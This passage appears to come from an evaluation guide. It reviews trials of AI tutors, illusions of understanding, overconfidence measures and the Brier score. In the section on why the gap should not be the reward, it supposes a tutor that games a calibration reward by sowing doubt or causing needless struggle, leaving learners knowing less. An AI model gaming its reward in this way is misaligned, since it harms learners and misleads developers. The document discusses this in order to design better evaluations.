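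Analysis by assignment, also called intention-to-treat, avoids this by counting everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. It gives the effect of offering people the tool, which is still 6 points. To estimate the effect on those who used it, the testers can divide 6 points by 0.8, the share who used it, which gives 7.5 points. This works only if the offer made no difference to the people who ignored it.

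### Two early trials that disagreed

One of the two 2025 trials that framed the debate about AI tutors was Bastani and colleagues' study of maths students in Turkish high schools. According to Contractor and Reyes, unrestricted GPT-4 lowered the students' later, unaided exam scores by 0.19 standard deviations. Bastani's team also tested a version that gave hints written by teachers and withheld the solutions. According to Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026), that version avoided the harm, though this is a weaker result than a gain.

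Kestin and colleagues taught Harvard undergraduates two physics lessons in random order, one in a well-designed active-learning class and one through an AI tutor built for the course. Oreopoulos and Low report that students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor as in the class, measured by a test right after the lesson. That is impressive because the comparison was strong: active-learning classes had the higher gains in Hake's survey of physics courses. But the test doesn't show how much students remembered later.

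### Trials with university students

Contractor and Reyes tested chatbots that had no special instructions for teaching. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay on it. Everyone had a short introductory text and could search the web, and half the students could also use ChatGPT or another AI. All the students then took a five-question test without help. A week later, they answered ten new questions and wrote a second essay, again without help.

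On the first test, students without AI access got 56.3% right, and those with it scored 6.7 points higher. A week later, the lead was 5.1 points. Both leads equal 0.27 standard deviations, because scores on the second, longer test were less spread out. If AI access made no difference, leads at least this large would occur about 3% of the time, so the evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming. These figures include all the students given access, whether or not they used it. About two-thirds of them used the ChatGPT account, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that those students gained 10 points on the first test.

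Cheating could explain part of the first result. Students in the AI group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during that test, and Contractor and Reyes calculate that the cheating accounts for at most about a third of the gain.

The measured effect on students' essays differed depending on whether they could use the AI while writing. When they could, access barely changed the quality of their essays. When they wrote without it a week later, the AI group scored 0.30 standard deviations higher for style and clarity and 0.26 higher for relevance to the question. Accuracy, use of evidence, organisation and overall quality also rose, but by amounts that chance could explain. With so many qualities compared, one or two clear differences could also be luck.

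Contractor and Reyes also had a language model sort the students' conversations. About half of the AI's users had worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and about a third had got it to do the work. In the first session, the students who handed over the work wrote much better essays than the control group (0.54 standard deviations). On the second test, a week later, neither group of users was clearly ahead of the control group, so the study doesn't show that asking for explanations is the better habit. The students also chose how to use the AI rather than being randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

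In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 students in a Berlin laboratory to different levels of access to an AI tutor. The students spent 25 minutes studying an economics text. Some had only the text, some had the tutor throughout, and some had to read for 10 minutes before they could open the tutor. They then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor.

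Students with continuous access scored 0.34 standard deviations above the text-only group, while those who had to read first scored 0.13 above it, which could be chance. The researchers had predicted that reading first would work better. The difference between the two kinds of access also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066), so the evidence is too weak to conclude that making students wait does harm. Students with continuous access still read for almost six minutes, on average, before asking anything. Both tutor groups estimated their own scores about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the text-only group did, although only the continuous-access group had clearly learned more. The researchers did not test the students again later.

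OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial of study mode, a setting in which ChatGPT guides students with questions and checks their understanding. The trial included more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. A control group studied with Google Search, YouTube and similar resources, with AI overviews switched off, while two other groups used slightly different versions of study mode. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group in microeconomics, but OpenAI found no clear difference in neuroscience.

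The 15% is relative, so it would mean 69 marks against 60, for example. OpenAI gives no standard deviation, so the result is hard to compare with the others, and it describes the analysis as unfinished. It also mentions technical problems that cut into study time in neuroscience. These may explain the weaker result there, but chance might also produce one success in two subjects if study mode has a small effect in both.

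### Trials in schools

The trial by Oreopoulos and Low is larger and longer than any of these. In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, they randomly chose year groups to use Khan Academy, a website for practising maths, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of supplying answers. Over two school years, pupils who were behind in maths used both in the schools' existing daily remedial sessions. The other year groups had their usual remedial lessons, which also included some practice software in 14 of the 18 schools.

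The outcome measure was the maths test that the district gives all its pupils each term. Assignment to the programme raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by 0.08 in the second year. The two-year average effect falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the separate analysis by term passes it. Pupils left the remedial sessions as they improved, so many of those counted in the second year were no longer using the programme. Adjusting for this gives an estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of participation.

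It isn't clear that Khanmigo contributed to any of this. The assigned pupils also did about 30 minutes more Khan Academy practice a week, and their gain per hour of practice was similar to what other researchers have estimated for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Although 96% of the pupils messaged Khanmigo at some point, the typical pupil did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. To measure the tutor's own effect, the trial would have needed a third group that used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off.

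*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports much larger results from a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that favours questions and hints over answers. The trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Teachers in half the classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for about eight weeks. They set the goals, wrote the opening prompts, paired pupils at shared devices and led a discussion afterwards. The other classes had ordinary lessons.

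On a test at the end, the classes with Gemini were ahead by 0.258 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.488. The interval is wide partly because there were only 48 classes. The estimate adjusts for pupils' earlier scores, which is sensible because the Gemini classes started somewhat behind. Without that adjustment, the difference is 0.216 and could be due to chance. The gain came entirely from grade 8, where it was about 0.35, while grade 7 pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it.

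The LearnLM Team and Fab AI report a gain of 0.380 for pupils who completed the intended 12 hours. That calculation assumes that pupils who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing, which seems unlikely. The team also estimates a gain of 0.016 per hour of use, which comes to only 0.19 over 12 hours.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a study of 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in British schools who used Eedi's maths website. Pupils who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a prepared hint or an online chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted them and a human tutor approved or changed each one.

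When pupils tried the same question again, 93.0% of those helped by LearnLM got it right, against 91.2% of those with a human tutor alone and 65.4% of those given a hint. On a more demanding measure, the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic, the figures were 66.2%, 60.7% and 56.2%. Tutoring's advantage over hints shrank from about 26 to 28 points to between 5 and 10, so a trial that stopped at the repeated question would have made tutoring look far more effective. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors has a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so the two may be equally good. Since people checked every message LearnLM wrote, the result is also weak evidence of how well it would tutor alone.

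### Why the results differ

| Trial | Comparison | Last test | Result | Developer's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Web search and a short text | A week later | 0.27 SD | None; the college paid for it |
| Fischer and colleagues | Textbook only | Straight afterwards | 0.34 SD with continuous access, 0.13 with delayed access | A co-founder of the tutoring platform collaborated |
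| OpenAI | Web search and videos | Exam after studying | About 15% higher in one subject, unclear in the other | Ran the trial |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Usual remedial lessons, often with software | End of the school year | 0.06 SD | Gave advice and data |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | Ordinary lessons | End of the trial | 0.258 SD | Ran the trial with Fab AI |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Human tutor, or a prepared hint | Next topic | 5.5 points above human tutors, 10 above hints | Ran the trial with Eedi |

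(SD stands for standard deviations.)

Differences between the tests explain some of the variation. Middlebury's students answered questions about a topic they had spent half an hour on, while Tennessee's pupils took a general maths test. A programme usually has less effect on scores in a broad test, because the test covers much that the programme didn't. An effect of 0.06 over a year of school maths therefore can't be compared directly with one of 0.27 on a single topic, even though both are in standard deviations.

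What the AI does for the learner probably matters more. Contractor and Reyes compare their results with 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments, with an average effect of 0.18. They observe that losses often occurred where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains where it acted as a coach. In the Turkish trial, students were supposed to learn by solving problems, so a tool that solved the problems for them took away that practice. At Middlebury, students had a new topic to understand and little reason to finish early, because they had to stay for most of the hour. Contractor and Reyes warn against assuming that students would still learn more in ordinary coursework, where many would use the AI to save time.

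Stopping an AI from giving answers does not ensure that anyone learns from it. Khanmigo withheld answers, and most pupils didn't talk to it much. In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around Gemini, and their classes used it for about 15 hours on average. The trials also differ in who benefited. The gains went mainly to stronger pupils in Sierra Leone and were smallest for the weakest students at Middlebury, but in Berlin they went mainly to students who had scored below average at the start.

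Developers ran three of the six trials. OpenAI tested study mode, and Google worked with partners on the other two. A developer has reasons to choose a flattering comparison or test and to publish its successes first. Google's trial in Sierra Leone had good protections against this. The team registered its analysis plan in advance, and another organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Fab AI has since registered a similar trial in Indian science classes, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (2026), which was still running in August.

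A developer can also influence how people read a sound result. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, a post on Google DeepMind's website, Ghahramani (2026) describes the gain of 0.258 as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That estimate in years is so high because it is based on a typical year adding only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations. Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the Tennessee trial, but in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, its founder, Sal Khan, chose to "anchor on" the 0.14 for full participation. A school district deciding whether to adopt the programme should expect something nearer 0.06 or 0.08, because some of its pupils will not take part all year.

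### What records of conversations add

A trial takes weeks or months, while a developer can analyse a conversation as soon as it ends. Process signals measure how people use a tutor, including how often the tutor gives away an answer and how often the learner explains a step.

Process signals can help explain a trial's result. Without Khanmigo's message records, readers could easily have credited the AI with the whole gain in Tennessee. Oreopoulos and Low found that only 14.5% of pupils' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Another 39.4% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24.2% were clicks on suggested prompts, and the rest were mostly remarks like "idk" or off-task chat. A developer can tell from these figures that the next task is to get pupils to talk to the tutor.

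Ghahramani goes further and uses process signals as evidence that pupils were thinking. In Sierra Leone, a language model classified 91.4% of the conversations, weighted by length, as attempts to build understanding or skill. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. Ghahramani concludes that this kind of dialogue leaves the thinking to the pupil.

The figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The classifier was another Gemini model, and teachers wrote the opening prompts, so some of the apparent eagerness to learn may have been the teachers'. Pupils shared devices, so the researchers could not link conversations to individual test scores. A guiding question also doesn't guarantee a thoughtful reply, as the bare answers in Tennessee show.

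Even a thoughtful reply may not reflect what the learner can do alone. A tutor might ask a user in the invented study how many healthy people there are, how many of them test positive, and whether that is more than the number of sick people who test positive. The user answers each question correctly and concludes that most positive results are wrong. The tutor chose every step, even though the transcript looks like an excellent lesson. A week later, the same user may well wrongly answer 90% when given a new disease and no guiding questions.

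Greater use of a tool doesn't prove learning either. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading programme in American elementary schools. Some pupils used it alone, and others had a person with them who encouraged them but did not teach. The encouraged pupils read 71% more stories a week in one district and 80% more in the other, yet their reading scores did not improve. Baseline use was so low that the increase came to less than two extra hours over the whole trial. Measures can also move in opposite directions. In the trial reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, pupils with AI help attempted fewer questions but answered more accurately.

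OpenAI is trying to combine process signals with measures of what people can do. It developed its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford University's SCALE Initiative. Automatic classifiers pick out moments in a conversation when someone seems to be learning, and graders score those moments on whether the learner reached their goal and whether the model followed good teaching practice. Other graders look for changes in the same learner over time, such as in persistence or memory of earlier material. The suite also includes standard tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, and can incorporate exam results where schools provide them.

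Following the same people for months would fill a gap, since none of the university trials above lasted longer than about a week. But the graders judge conversations that took place with the AI present, and OpenAI was still validating the suite in March 2026, partly through a study of nearly 20,000 students in Estonia. Even if students with high-scoring conversations also did well in exams, that wouldn't show that the conversations taught them anything, because motivated students probably ask better questions and also study more. A stronger check would be to randomly assign students to different versions of the tutor and see whether the versions that score best with the graders also produce the best results on a later test taken without the AI.

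## Measuring the gap between felt and actual understanding

In the invented study, the tutor's users were on average 85% confident in their answers a week after their session, but only 64% of those answers were right. Test scores alone would not reveal this gap. To detect an illusion of understanding, testers have to measure both how well people think they understand something and what they can do, and the two measurements have to be comparable.

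### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a simple way to expose the illusion of understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, showing how each step causes the next, and rated their understanding again. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding once more.

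In studies of the illusion of explanatory depth, people rated their understanding lower after trying to write an explanation than they had before, because writing it showed them how much they couldn't explain. In two of the original studies, the effect was about 0.49 standard deviations. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports the same effect for devices in three studies with 607 participants in total.

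The illusion mainly concerns how things work. Rozenblit and Keil found much less overestimation, and by some accounts none, when they asked about facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise describe adults as much more accurate in judging these kinds of knowledge. One likely reason is that people can quickly check whether they know a fact. Someone asked for the capital of Peru notices at once if the name doesn't come. An explanation has many steps, and few people go through them all before saying they understand.

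The wording of the question may add to the effect. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that when someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker asks "How does this work?", they want instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Some participants may have rated how well they could use a zipper, then had to explain its parts. A tester should therefore ask "How well could you explain why most positive results on this test are wrong?" rather than "How well do you understand screening?"

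People who know more about a subject can still overestimate how well they understand it. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics, such as how WiFi works. A good tutor could therefore increase both its users' understanding and how much they overestimate it.

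To assess a tutor with Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, testers should also mark the written explanation, using a rubric like the one for the screening problem. The procedure alone compares two self-ratings, so a fall from 6 to 4 shows that the person has become less sure, but not whether 4 is accurate. Since writing an explanation may itself teach people something, testers should ask for it after the main test or from only some of the participants.

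### Lessons that feel better and teach less

Students can misjudge how much they have learned from a whole lesson. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to lectures or active classes. The lecturers were experienced and highly rated. Both groups received the same content and handouts, and the instructor did not promote either method to students. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less.

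The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* describes an experiment with almost 150 Harvard undergraduates. The students who had lectures agreed more strongly than the others that they had enjoyed the class, had learned a great deal and wished all their physics courses were taught that way. The researchers repeated the experiment the following semester and got the same results.

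A developer who compares two tutors by asking users which one taught them more could easily pick the worse one. Users can make the same mistake when they choose for themselves. The programmers in the next section, for example, preferred the tool that left them understanding less.

Students do not always feel this way about active classes. A summary from Boise State University notes that the Harvard students had little experience of them. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a randomised trial in which medical students rated active sessions higher on the same four measures: enjoyment, learning, the instructor's effectiveness and whether they wanted more courses like it. The researchers suggest that these students may have been better judges of their own learning because they had all completed a degree and a year of medical school, but the difference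 in subject could also explain the higher ratings.

*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a result closer to the Harvard one. In classes with little group activity, 77% of students agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. This is only an association, so the classes may have differed in other ways. Because studies have found results in both directions, a developer can't correct users' ratings by assuming that they learned more from the tutor they liked less.

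### Studies of people who used AI

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. It predicts that the illusion will grow as access becomes easier. Two recent studies are relevant, though neither tests the prediction directly.

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to one of four AI assistants. The first was an ordinary chatbot that gave full answers. The second asked users to explain its answers in their own words and corrected their mistakes. The third offered counterarguments and questions about plausible alternatives, and the fourth gave hints and held back the solution. Everyone spent a few minutes learning an academic concept and up to 15 minutes on a coin-weighing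 puzzle. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

On the first task, users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 on average and scored 1.90 out of 3. Those who had to explain the answers back rated theirs lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. Eleftheriou and colleagues conclude that the ordinary chatbot made people overconfident and that explaining the answers back brought people's ratings closest to their actual understanding.

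The direction is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. The four groups' score differences on the first task could be due to chance (p = 0.156). The differences were clearer on the puzzle (p = 0.016), where the group with hints did much better than the group with the ordinary chatbot. Eleftheriou and colleagues do not report a clear test of whether the groups' ratings of their own understanding differed, and they did not test anyone later. The ordinary chatbot also gave longer answers and lacked the quizzes and summaries that the other three offered, so tutoring style was not the only difference.

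A rating out of 5 is also hard to compare with a score out of 3. If the lowest possible rating counts as 0% and the highest as 100%, the ordinary chatbot's users rated themselves at 91% and scored 63%, a gap of 28 points. Those who explained back rated themselves at 83% and scored 79%, a gap of 4 points. But nobody told the participants that a rating of 5 meant full marks. Someone might give a 5 because they followed everything the chatbot wrote, without expecting to answer every question correctly.

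In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) paid 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, for example whether a speaker mentioned family as a reason for getting vaccinated. Some participants saw labels suggested by a language model, and others worked alone. Afterwards, everyone rated how well they understood the task, how confident they were in their answers, how well they understood the community's concerns and how well they could explain them.

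On the New York conversations, which made up most of the study, participants who saw suggestions rated themselves higher than those who worked alone, but their actual understanding showed no matching change. Schroeder and colleagues mixed in two check questions for each person, based on excerpts that nearly everyone in an earlier exercise had labelled the same way. People failed 11.6% of these checks overall, and the failure rate did not differ significantly between those with and without suggestions.

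The study shows that people can feel they understand more while a basic check detects no improvement. It doesn't establish that their understanding stayed the same, because two easy questions per person can reveal that somebody has misunderstood the task altogether but would probably miss a moderate gain or loss. The checks also tested labelling, while two of the four ratings were about the community.

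The participants also relied heavily on GPT-4's suggestions. When people worked alone, a majority of them chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When they could see its suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%. Some of their confidence may therefore have come from agreeing with an answer already on the screen.

In a Berlin trial, Fischer and colleagues asked students to estimate their own test scores, so that estimates and results could be compared on the same scale. There too, one group's estimates were higher without a clear gain in learning.

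### Predicted scores and the overconfidence gap

Testers can ask people for two numbers in the same units as the test. Before people see the questions, testers ask them to predict their score: "You will get ten new problems about screening tests. How many will you get right?" Then, after people write each answer but before they learn whether it is right, testers ask how confident they are in it.

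A user's predicted score can differ from her average confidence in her answers. Suppose she predicts that she will get 9 of 10 problems right, reports an average confidence of 70% after working through them, and gets 6 right. Her prediction was 30 percentage points too high, but her average confidence was only 10 points too high. As in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, trying the task made her less sure of herself. The prediction matters more for judging whether she will stop studying too early, while her confidence in a wrong answer matters more for judging whether she will act on it.

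People need to know what the percentages mean. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches how often a person is right, so about 80% of the answers someone is 80% sure of should be correct. On a question with five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, so nobody should need to state less than 20% confidence in the option they chose.

The overconfidence gap is the average stated confidence minus the share of answers that are correct. For the invented study it is

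AI tutor: 85% − 64% = 21 points

Web search: 62% − 58% = 4 points

A gap of 4 points in a group of 100 could be chance. The difference between the two gaps is 17 points, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way if people in the same group state similar confidence. The invented study therefore gives better evidence that the tutor makes people overconfident than that it teaches them more, since the tutor's 6-point lead on the test could easily be chance.

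The gap is much less useful for judging an individual who has answered only one problem. If everyone in a group states 64% confidence and 64% of them are right, the group is perfectly calibrated, but each person who was wrong looks 64 points overconfident and each person who was right looks 36 points underconfident. The same thing happens in milder form when testers group people by their scores on a short test, because the lowest scorers include some who were merely unlucky. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that this explains part of the well-known finding that people with little skill overestimate themselves, though researchers disagree about how much.

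Averages can also hide whether people know which of their answers are right. Each of the 100 web searchers might have stated 62% confidence. Or the 58 who were right might have stated 100% and the 42 who were wrong about 10%. The gap is 4 points in both cases, but in the second case nearly everyone knows whether to trust their answer.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, does detect that difference. For a single answer it is

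(p − o)²

where p is the stated confidence as a fraction, and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A tester averages this over all the answers, and lower is better. Someone who is 90% sure and right loses 0.01, while someone who is 90% sure and wrong loses 0.81. If every web searcher states 62%, the group's average loss is 0.2452. If those who are right state 100% and the others 10%, it is about 0.004.

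The score also penalises overconfidence. If everyone in the tutor's group states 85%, the 64% who are right lose 0.15² = 0.0225 each, and the 36% who are wrong lose 0.85² = 0.7225 each. The expected loss is

0.64 × 0.0225 + 0.36 × 0.7225 = 0.2745

If they all state 64% instead, it is

0.64 × 0.36² + 0.36 × 0.64² = 0.2304

They would have done better even by all stating 50%, which always gives a loss of 0.25.

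In general, if a share q of the answers is right and everyone states the confidence p, the expected loss is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is the square of the overconfidence gap. For the tutor's group it is 0.21² = 0.0441, the difference between 0.2745 and 0.2304. This term is smallest when p equals q, so people get the best expected score by stating what they think their chances are. This is why the formula squares the error. If the loss were the distance between p and o, people who were right 64% of the time would lose 0.46 on average by stating 64% and only 0.36 by stating 100%, so the scoring would encourage them to exaggerate.

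The Brier score combines how much people know with how well they judge their own knowledge. A better score can mean that they learned more, became more realistic about how much they know, or got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Testers should therefore report the score alongside the share of correct answers and the overconfidence gap.

### Why the gap should not be the reward

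A developer who finds a gap of 21 points might want to train the tutor to reduce it. The tutor could do this by teaching people more, but making them doubt themselves is much easier. It could end each session with a warning that most people get this kind of problem wrong, or follow every correct answer with "Are you sure?" The table compares invented groups in which everyone states the same confidence.

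| Invented group | Right | Stated confidence | Gap | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor's users as they are | 64% | 85% | 21 points | 0.2745 |
| Web searchers | 58% | 62% | 4 points | 0.2452 |
| Users who learned nothing and doubt themselves | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.2400 |
| Users who learned a wrong method and distrust it | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.0900 |

A reward based on the gap would favour the last two groups over the tutor's users, although the tutor's users know the most. If the developer subtracted the gap from the reward, the tutor would earn even more reward by making people underrate themselves, because the gap would become negative. The Brier score discourages exaggeration when people are scored on their own forecasts, but it doesn't protect against a tutor that can change how often they are right. For example, a group that gets every answer wrong, and is certain that it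 will, gets a perfect score of 0.

Needless doubt also does harm. A patient who correctly works out that her chance of having a disease is 1 in 12 gains little if she then defers to a leaflet that puts the chance at 90%. Testers should use the gap to find out what is wrong with a tutor, and judge any fix by whether it narrows the gap without lowering unaided scores.

Rewarding an AI tutor for learners' effort or confusion would be no better than rewarding it for their feeling of having learned. Deslauriers and McCarty, in *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, advise teachers to tell students that mental struggle is a sign of deep learning. This reassurance is useful in a well-designed physics class, where the difficulty comes from working on the material. But a tutor rewarded for struggle could cause it by writing obscure explanations or leaving out a fact the learner needs.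 Learners would then work harder and learn less, and the tutor could still tell them that the difficulty was a good sign.

More effort didn't reliably go with better scores in Eleftheriou and colleagues' study either. The group with hints scored highest on the puzzle, yet its average workload rating was the lowest of the four groups, at 2.90. The groups' workload ratings did not differ significantly.

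### When felt understanding is informative

People judge some kinds of their own knowledge more accurately than others. A user who says she knows which form to fill in, or how to reset a router, is probably right, given what Mills and Keil report about facts and procedures. But if she says she understands why the router keeps failing, that claim needs to be tested.

Users' ratings of their own understanding are also better informed after they have tried to explain something or solve a problem without help than straight after they read the AI's answer. A tutor could ask for a short explanation before the rating, which would take about a minute and could also help the user notice what they don't understand.

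Low ratings are useful even when high ones are not. If a user says that he lost the thread when the tutor divided 9 by 108, the tutor can return to that step without waiting for a test. He may be wrong about how much he understood, but checking takes little time. If many users' ratings drop suddenly at the same point in a lesson, the explanation there may be unclear and is worth investigating.

Felt understanding also affects what people do next. Someone who feels hopeless may give up on a tutor that was teaching them well, and someone who feels they have mastered screening tests sees no reason to come back and practise. To predict either decision, developers need to know how well users think they understand, even when users are mistaken.

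## Measuring understanding when there is no syllabus

Most people who use an AI assistant want something like a website, a contract or a data analysis rather than a course, and nobody has written a test on that particular work. A tester can still find out what they understand, but must first decide what to ask and where the right answers will come from.

### Questions about the user's own work

Researchers can draw their questions from the work itself. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to program a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. They randomly assigned half the students to use an agent, an AI system that edited their files directly and let them accept or reject each change. The rest used a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only short, generic snippets, so they had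 to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The students then answered twelve questions about the program they had just submitted, seeing only the snippets of it included in the questions. A language model tailored the questions to each program. For example, one question was what would happen if the label on the game's status line changed from "status" to "game-status" and nothing else changed. (The status line would stop updating, because the rest of the program would still use the old label.) There were three questions of each type in the table.

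| Question | Agent | Chatbot | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The students with the agent completed more of the game, and sooner, but they knew much less about what they had handed in. On the two-snippet questions, they recognised their own code only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The wrong options don't seem to have made the answers easy to guess, since two students who tried a sample of the questions without seeing the programs scored 38%.

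The results in the table are less clear than the paper's subtitle, which says that agents harm understanding. The largest gap is in recognising code, which mostly tests memory. The last row comes closest to measuring understanding, in the sense of seeing how things depend on one another, and the groups were level on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still understand how their website behaves but not the code behind it. The second explanation seems more likely, because neither group got more than about three-quarters of the questions right. The gap in the third row still matters, because someone who doesn't know what a piece of code is for will struggle to repair it.

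To see whether the difference mattered in practice, Balepur and colleagues gave each student 20 minutes to add three features, such as a reset button, to their own game. This time all the students had only the chatbot, because the researchers expected some to break a complete ban on AI. The agent group scored about 4 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval ran from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so the study found no clear difference.

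That result may combine two opposite effects. The researchers estimate that starting from better programs raised the agent users' scores on the new task by about 18 points, and that understanding their code less well lowered those scores by about 20. The estimate is tentative because researchers can't randomly assign students to understand their code, and the students who understood it best may have been better programmers in ways the background quiz missed. A future study could separate the effects by repairing every program before the second task, so that everyone extends a working game.

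Other differences between the groups complicate the comparison. The agent's users had more code to remember in their main file (125 lines on average, against 83) and had spent less time on it. The chatbot's users had finished less of the game, which might have led the language model to write easier questions for them, although comprehension had little relation to how much of the game a student had completed. All the tests took place in one session, so they don't measure what students remembered a week later.

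Unlike the people in many studies of the illusion of understanding, these students had a fair idea of how much they understood. Their ratings of their own understanding rose and fell with their test results, and the agent's users rated theirs lower than the chatbot's users did. The students still preferred the agent to the chatbot, and even those who had used the chatbot rated using an agent next time 3.9 out of 5, against 2.7 for the chatbot. They rated being able to switch between the two highest, at 4.1. So training on users' preferences is a problem even when users know how little they understand.

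### Understanding one's work and learning a skill

A student might know every line of code in her game and still be unable to write a different game. Questions about finished work therefore can't replace a test of general skill, which requires new problems.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how well software engineers learned Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. According to DevClass (2026), the study recruited 52 mainly junior engineers who knew Python but had never used Trio. They all completed two tasks with Trio, half of the engineers with AI help, and then took a 14-question quiz. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on debugging questions.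 The group with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Some people with AI learned much more than others. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that those who engaged with the material tended to learn and those who handed over the work tended not to, but that people had chosen for themselves how to use the AI. The same survey describes trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The Middlebury trial found a gain of 0.27, so the harm is not universal.

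A developer could measure both kinds of learning in one study. Balepur and colleagues' background quiz used one question, chosen at random, from each of twelve pairs, so that the other twelve could later serve as a post-test of general web programming knowledge. A tool might do well on one measure and badly on the other. Which matters more depends on whether the user has to maintain this program or write a new one.

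### Predicting what a system will do

People who rely on an AI system also need to know how it behaves. A tester can show them an explanation of some of its decisions, take the explanation away, and ask what the system would do in new cases.

Explanations that seem clear often fail this kind of test. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) showed 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 online how much each input contributed to a single prediction. Participants felt they understood the system less well once the researchers examined their understanding, much as people become less confident that they understand zippers when they have to explain how one works.

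In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) looked at what people wrongly read into such explanations. Their example was an AI that scores applications for a higher credit limit. One type of explanation shows how much each fact about an applicant, such as their record of paying on time, raised or lowered their score. Another uses curves to show how the score would change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same. All nine people in a first set of interviews used the curves to judge which facts had mattered most to the applicant's current score, which the curves don't show. All nine also assumed that one applicant's curves applied to others.

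Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Each person saw one type of explanation for two applicants and later answered ten questions about two new applicants. The correct answer to six of the ten was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw how much each fact had contributed, and got no further help, answered 68% of the four answerable questions correctly but only 49% of all ten, which implies that they got about 37% of the unanswerable questions right. Someone who had learned nothing and always chose "cannot tell" would have scored 60% overall.

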